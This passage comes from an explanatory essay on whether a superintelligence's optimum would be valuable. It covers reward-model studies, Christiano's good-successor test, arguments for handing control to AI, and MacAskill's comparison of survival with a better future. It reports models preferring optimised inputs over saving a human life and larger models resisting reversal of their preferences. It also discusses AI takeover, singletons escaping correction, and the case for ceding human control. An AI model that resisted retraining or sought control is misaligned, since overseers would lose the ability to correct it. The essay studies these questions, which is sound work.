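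Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking of about 7,500 things and ideas, drawn from a website where 12,515 people had chosen between pairs of them. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model therefore ordered about 65 per cent of pairs as people did, and about 78 per cent as another reward model did.

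The rankings agreed less at the very top. People ranked the universe first, while the reward models on average ranked it 320th. The top item was unconditional love for five of the ten models, the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for one, and "Sports bra" for another. A mistake about one item in 7,500 hardly affects the correlation, but it would determine everything a maximizer did.

For longer answers, the researchers used a program that kept swapping tokens to raise the score. Many of the best strings it found were ungrammatical. One included a claim to be the ultimate answer and praise for authentic love and imperfection, and it ended with cheers to a friend. This is a worse answer than "love", though it still consists mostly of pleasant words. The program could not try every string, so there may be much stranger ones with higher scores.

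A reward model's top answer is not a language model's utility maximum. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating a reward model as the values of the system it helps train. Developers also avoid maximizing the reward model's score, because earlier work cited by Christian and colleagues found that doing so makes a language model's answers degenerate. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory, the optimal model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its earlier probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

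To take invented numbers, suppose a model already gives a sensible answer half the time, and the reward model scores this answer 5. A meaningless jumble scores 15, but the model's chance of producing it is one in a trillion.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the jumble appears, compared with the sensible answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Once for every 23 million |
| 0.5 | Once for every 1,000 |
| 0.25 | About 470,000 times as often |

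The reward model's top answer is the same in all three rows, but the language model almost never gives it when the penalty is strong. Current systems stay close to human text partly because of limits like this penalty. A superintelligence that chose plans purely by their score would have no such limit unless the scoring favored having one.

*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 project by the Center for AI Safety, contains the closest experiment to a search for a model's own favourite state. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of inputs, and adjusted the text and images to make a model choose them more often. The best text for one model described sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread, a warm cup of tea and the hand of a loved one. In contrived settings, models chose optimised text over saving a human life.

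That text comes from human ideas of a good afternoon, so it supports the hopeful view more than one might expect. But preferring it to someone's life suggests a poor sense of proportion, if the model took the choice seriously. A universe filled with copies of the same perfect afternoon would also resemble the future Yudkowsky fears from a mind without boredom, though the experiment doesn't show that a model would prefer more than one copy.

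Each image was 256 by 256 pixels, and the researchers could adjust every pixel directly. The best ones look like noise to a human, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. Fortune (2026) reported that an image of this kind also made a model less likely to end a conversation.

An image without kittens that a model rates highly because it mistakenly detects kittens is much like an artificial sweetener. But the fault may be in the model's perception rather than its values. A superintelligence would presumably notice that the image contained no kittens. It would then lose interest if it wanted kittens, but it would have no reason to stop looking if it wanted only the internal state that the image produced.

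The evidence on whether models seek such states is mixed. The Center for AI Safety found that its optimised inputs could cause strong, repetitive attempts to get more of them, and concluded that blindly maximising AIs' preferences was unlikely to give people what they want. But *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* reports that OLMo-2-32B gave itself the pleasant internal state no more often than it did when the researchers imposed no state. The two projects used different models and stimuli, and in both, the models could affect only what happened inside a test.

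### Would it go to the limit?

The claim applies most clearly to a system that ranks every outcome by a single score and searches for the highest score without settling for one that is good enough. A trained system might differ in several ways.

The first superintelligence might settle for a "good enough" outcome, in which case a flourishing future could satisfy its goal as well as a wasteland could. For example, suppose an agent gains nothing from paperclips beyond the first million, and accepts the first plan it finds that gives at least a 99 per cent chance of making that million. It could build a factory and leave the galaxies alone. But it could also build a second machine that maximises paperclips, since that plan meets the same standard. To be safe, the agent would also need some reason to prefer plans that change little.

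A system could also balance many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI with "a thousand different goals that are all weird and alien". As in the 90-unit example, maximizing a linear score would mean giving everything to one goal, while diminishing returns would let each have a share.

*Utility Engineering* offers slight evidence of diminishing returns. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of some good, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' utilities very well. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A system that maximised a sum of logarithms would divide resources among its goals in proportion to their weights.

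Suppose, then, that a superintelligence has a thousand equally weighted goals of this kind, of which 999 are worthless and one is for other minds to flourish. It would devote a thousandth of its resources to flourishing minds, or 20 million of the about 20 billion reachable galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, 99.9 per cent of the possible value would be lost, so the "tiny fraction" version of the claim would still be true, but the result would not be near-null. On this picture, training has to produce some real concern for other minds, and the exact amount matters much less. If it produced none, all of the system's resources would go to worthless goals.

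The logarithmic curves come from short questions about one good at a time, and no one knows whether they would hold at the scale of galaxies. The diminishing returns in what a model says about lives may also be a poor guide to how it would act.

Finally, the system might have no overall ranking, only a collection of habits, rules and current tasks. It could still do terrible damage, but it would have no utility maximum, so the claim would not apply to it. The usual reason to expect such a system to become more coherent is that circular preferences waste resources. An agent that has them might pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with what it started with, but less money. Rivals could exploit this repeatedly. A singleton has no rivals, so it would be under less pressure to become coherent, though it could still waste its own resources by cycling through the same states.

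In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more coherent as the models became more capable, even though no rivals were exploiting them in the test. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. If a superintelligence did resist such changes, its utility maximum would reflect whatever mixture of human concerns and accidental drives it had when its developers lost the ability to retrain it.

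## What follows for giving one superintelligence control of the future

Suppose a superintelligence has a worthless optimum and its developers can no longer retrain it. Other people could still limit the damage if they had enough power of their own. They could shut the system down, trade with it so that it leaves some galaxies alone, or put their own share of resources to better use. They lose all these options if the superintelligence is a singleton. Nobody can correct it, because it can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it has no need to bargain on equal terms when it can take whatever others would offer. It might leave humans a planet, but only if its own goal gave it a reason to.

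### One power or several

Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence, but only one superintelligence has a good goal and the other nine would produce nothing of value. Either one of the ten takes everything by luck, or they divide the galaxies equally. The table gives the expected value of each outcome, where 1 is the value of all the galaxies if the superintelligence with the good goal controlled them.

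| What happens | Value grows in proportion to galaxies | Value grows with the square root of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One system takes everything | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| They divide the galaxies equally | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| They divide them after wasting 30% on conflict | 0.07 | 0.26 |

If value grows in proportion to resources, dividing the galaxies among several systems removes the gamble but doesn't raise the expected value, and any waste lowers it. If the first galaxies matter more than later ones, division is much better, even with a good deal of waste. Trade could help in both cases, since systems that want different things can swap. But a system could also extract concessions by threatening to create something its rivals hate.

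The example assumes that one of the ten has a good goal. If all the developers used similar training methods, they might all make the same mistake, and dividing the galaxies would then save nothing.

Competition could also make good goals less likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from 2018, Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. People who could keep their land and resources whatever anyone else did could develop AI slowly and carefully. But most of the resources in space are unclaimed, and a country with a ten-year lead in technology would probably claim more of them. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the AI that is best at gaining influence over one that reliably shares their values. Christiano then qualified his claim. He said people would hurry even without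 rivals because they want nicer things next year, and guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large.

In the same interview, he thought it much more likely that AI would spread widely than that one project would take over the world. The first developers to reach human-level AI would be working in a world already full of systems almost as good.

A world can have many AI systems without having many independent powers. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a world in which 10 billion humans have delegated almost all their work to 100 billion AIs. If the AIs' goals differ from people's, people may be unable to take the work back, because the AIs also run most of the militaries that matter. He did not expect a war. In his default picture, humanity resembles a very rich person whose orders to subordinates have no effect and who never learns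 whom to hold responsible. People would lose control about as thoroughly as they would under a singleton, even though no single system is in charge.

### Christiano's test for a good successor

Losing control might be acceptable if whatever took over used the universe well. In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would use it well. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned one has aims of its own. He was thinking mainly of how they would use other stars and galaxies, not of what would happen to people on Earth.

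Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, though he doesn't think either comparison is close. Optimists imagine machines spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but he imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading instead and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. PepsiCo's profits might turn out to be valuable in themselves, but someone would have to argue for that.

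Barnett replies, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that an AI with such preferences could still be conscious. Consciousness would be a strong reason to treat it well. But Christiano separates whether an AI deserves our care from whether it wants good things. A prisoner, for example, deserves humane treatment even if nobody should make him president. Christiano thinks what an AI wants matters far more for the long-run future than what it feels.

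He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, and that companies will make this more likely by building AIs to seem sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like system might be better than any human at seeming human, and people who doubted it would look like moral monsters. He grants that people could also make the opposite mistake, because they are capable of being terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

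His test is a choice between giving the AI control of the world and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. An AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control.

Let an aligned future be worth 1, extinction 0 and the successor's future *v*. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the AI turns it down only if *v* is greater than 0.9.

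However, extinction would be worth more than 0 if valuable alien life could later use our galaxies. If that made extinction worth 0.5, the gamble would be worth 0.95 and the test would be harder to pass.

The test also measures a successor against what people with an aligned AI would achieve. If they would reach only 10% of the best attainable value, a successor could pass with slightly more than 9%. A good successor's optimum might therefore be low in value compared with the best attainable future.

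A reader of the post objected that any AI good enough to pass must be aligned. This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means. A system that took no interest in our wishes would be unaligned in Christiano's sense, even if it happened to want a world we would love.

### Could an unaligned AI pass?

Christiano calls his own argument that some unaligned AI could pass "completely insane". Suppose we simulated a planet like Earth until evolution produced an intelligent species, then showed its members the real world and gave them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would hand its world to a similar civilisation. The universe would contain the same range of values as before, only in different places, and everyone would have avoided a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

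Because the new owners would already be running on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do. They would then be closer in speed to any AI they built, so Christiano expects them to find aligning that AI easier than we would.

An unkind civilisation could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new world without giving up its old one. The simulators would therefore hand over control only to a species that would do the same in their position. If one species in ten qualified, they would need about ten attempts to find one. A commenter doubted that anyone could reliably judge which species qualified. The simulators would have to predict how aliens would behave in a situation too complicated to simulate in full, which might be about as difficult as aligning an AI.

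Even if the argument works, it shows only that some unaligned AI would be a good successor. No company plans to re-run evolution on a simulated planet, and training a system to earn high scores on programming tasks is a very different process. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that, before looking at the details, he would not expect most unaligned AIs to come close to the best outcome.

His overall guess in 2018 was that an unaligned AI's flourishing on its own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value we lose by building it. He was very unsure, and said more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent.

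If everything would otherwise be lost, the future of an average unaligned AI is worth 0.25 on the scale used above. Perhaps a quarter of these AIs would be good successors, creating futures as good as ours, and the rest would create nothing of value. It would then be extremely useful to know which are the good ones. Or perhaps every one would create a future a quarter as good as ours, and none would be a good successor. Either way, someone who accepts the figure should prefer the gamble to an unaligned AI chosen at random, unless the gamble's chance of extinction is above 75 per cent.

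Christiano sounded gloomier when he spoke to Filan in 2021. He said that if people failed at alignment "maximally", the future would lose close to 100 per cent of its value, though it would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. He may not have changed his mind, since he was describing an extreme failure and did not mention his earlier guess.

### Keeping the decision open

Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His reason is option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. People with an aligned AI could spend a long time working out what they want before deciding whether to hand over the universe, a decision they couldn't reverse.

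Suppose people with an aligned AI would create a future worth 1, while a candidate has an 80 per cent chance of creating one worth 1.2 and a 20 per cent chance of creating one worth nothing. Handing over control at once has an expected value of 0.96, so the candidate passes the test. But if people first studied the candidate and handed over control only if it was good, the expected value would be 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the study takes little time and effort and reaches the right answer.

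Option value also depends on people using the time to study the question. They might never do so, or AI might gradually change what they want while they put it off. Christiano told Filan that a society that had gone down a bad path would be happy with where it was, and no outsider would be there to tell it to try again.

### People who would welcome AI successors

The idea that machines should inherit the future is older than this debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI and not fear it. The writer Daniel Faggella would welcome only what he calls a worthy successor.

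One argument for welcoming such AIs compares them with our descendants. We would resent it if our ancestors had tried to impose their values on us forever, so we should not do the same to our successors. Another argument is that evolution produced humans without being directed at goodness, so training, if it is a similar process, may produce something equally worthwhile. Christiano summarises this view for 80,000 Hours as "we should pay it forward". A person who did not know whether she would have human values or the AI's might have no reason to favour either.

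People who argue from evolution dispute only how likely a paperclip maximizer is, not whether one is possible. Christiano does not rely much on the comparison with descendants. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, thought the comparison failed because people from 500 years ago had much the same design as we do, while an AI might not.

One reader commenting on Christiano's post rejected the value judgement instead. He thought paperclip maximizers realistic but "not really that bad". He would rather not become paperclips, but he could be happy that humanity had left a permanent mark on the universe. He also expected his descendants' values in a million years to seem nearly as ridiculous to him as paperclip-making. Christiano answered that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would be nearly as important as avoiding extinction. The reader replied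 that it might be 99 per cent of the way to flourishing. Christiano said he had rarely met this view.

Christiano's test partly avoids Robin Hanson's charge of partiality towards humans, because it can apply to anyone. A dynasty of humans whose future was worth less than 0.9 would fail it too. Hanson disputes that AIs would do worse than humans, and the test doesn't settle that question.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) agrees that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, but argues for handing it to morally reflective ones. On this view, humans have only a modest amount of each virtue, while developers could make AIs as compassionate and honest as they liked. A superintelligence could also make difficult decisions faster and better, and might find moral truths, if there are any, that people would miss or ignore. For instance, most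 people give no thought to the suffering of wild animals, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice from an AI would change this.

Under the proposal, people should hand over most decisions only once they have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should also have stable preferences, be very good at philosophy and be willing to change their values for good reasons. They should have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while the AIs decided what to do with more distant galaxies.

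Bentham's Bulldog rejects the assumption that keeping humans in charge is the cautious choice. In the best future the essay considers, AIs pursue the correct values. A compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of that future's value. An unguided future, which the writer expects if humans never hand over control, would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value, and therefore less than 1 per cent of the best future's.

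If one applies these guesses without their conditions, they imply that handing control to a system with a 5 per cent chance of pursuing the correct values and a 95 per cent chance of making paperclips is better than leaving humans in charge forever. Handing over is worth 0.05, at least five times as much. But people could also wait before handing over. If a century of testing would raise the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent, waiting is worth about ten times as much as handing over now, provided that nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

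The case for handing over control therefore depends mostly on its conditions, and the hardest to check may be skill at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans. A system that knew what philosophers admire might impress them without caring about the truth. A wrong answer would be much harder to correct if the AIs had become a singleton by then. One of the essay's safeguards is to hand control to several different AIs, and only where they agree.

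### If a person took over instead

An aligned superintelligence does what its operators want, so it could make one person or a small group into a singleton. Bentham's Bulldog warns that companies or governments might build AIs to serve their own narrow interests, and suggests an international project as one way to prevent this.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that a takeover by a human might be worse than a takeover by an AI. He observed that present models are in many ways kinder, more patient and more honest than people. But neither an AI nor a person that has seized power is typical. The AI's developers presumably trained it not to seize power, so the takeover is evidence that their training failed and that its other values may be strange too. People who seize power are likely to be more ruthless than average, and some enjoy cruelty.

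A human ruler would almost certainly be conscious and would probably care about at least a few other people, which makes a universe of paperclips or puppet shows less likely. But Carlsmith's comparison of people whose values differ only slightly suggests that this doesn't guarantee a good use of distant galaxies. A human ruler might also deliberately cause suffering out of spite or revenge, which an indifferent machine would have no reason to do. Human rule may therefore reduce the risk of a worthless future but raise the risk of one worse than nothing, so someone who gives suffering extra weight could reasonably prefer the machine.

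A human dictator could at least have second thoughts, and one who grew wiser might share power or ask what other people wanted. But superintelligent help could let a dictator stay in power for as long as he liked, with nobody able to make him reconsider.

### Comparing survival with a better future

This affects how much effort should go into preventing catastrophe and how much into improving the future if it is avoided. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe, such as extinction or AI takeover, that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. He also supposes that, if humanity does get through, the future will be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best.

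Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent of the best possible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points and 36 times as large. Even raising the value of the future if humanity survives from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk.

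The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. With a 95 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 5 per cent of the best, the ratio is 361, and with 99 per cent and 1 per cent it is 9,801. It also compares complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill thinks improving a surviving future is probably the harder task, and so claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

He counts an AI takeover as worth roughly nothing. If an unaligned AI's future were worth a quarter of a human one, as Christiano guesses, it would be worth 2.5 per cent of the best. If the entire 20 per cent risk came from such AIs, removing it would then gain 1.5 points rather than 2.

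The calculation shows how giving control to an obedient singleton could also be a serious mistake. Suppose people gave control to a superintelligence that prevented every catastrophe and then locked in the future they would have created anyway, worth 10 per cent as much as the best possible one. They would gain the 2 points but permanently lose any chance of the other 90.

MacAskill would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. A singleton could in principle protect such a society, and Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to contain many agents with their own goals. The singleton would need to prevent catastrophes and leave most other choices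 open, including whether to replace it.
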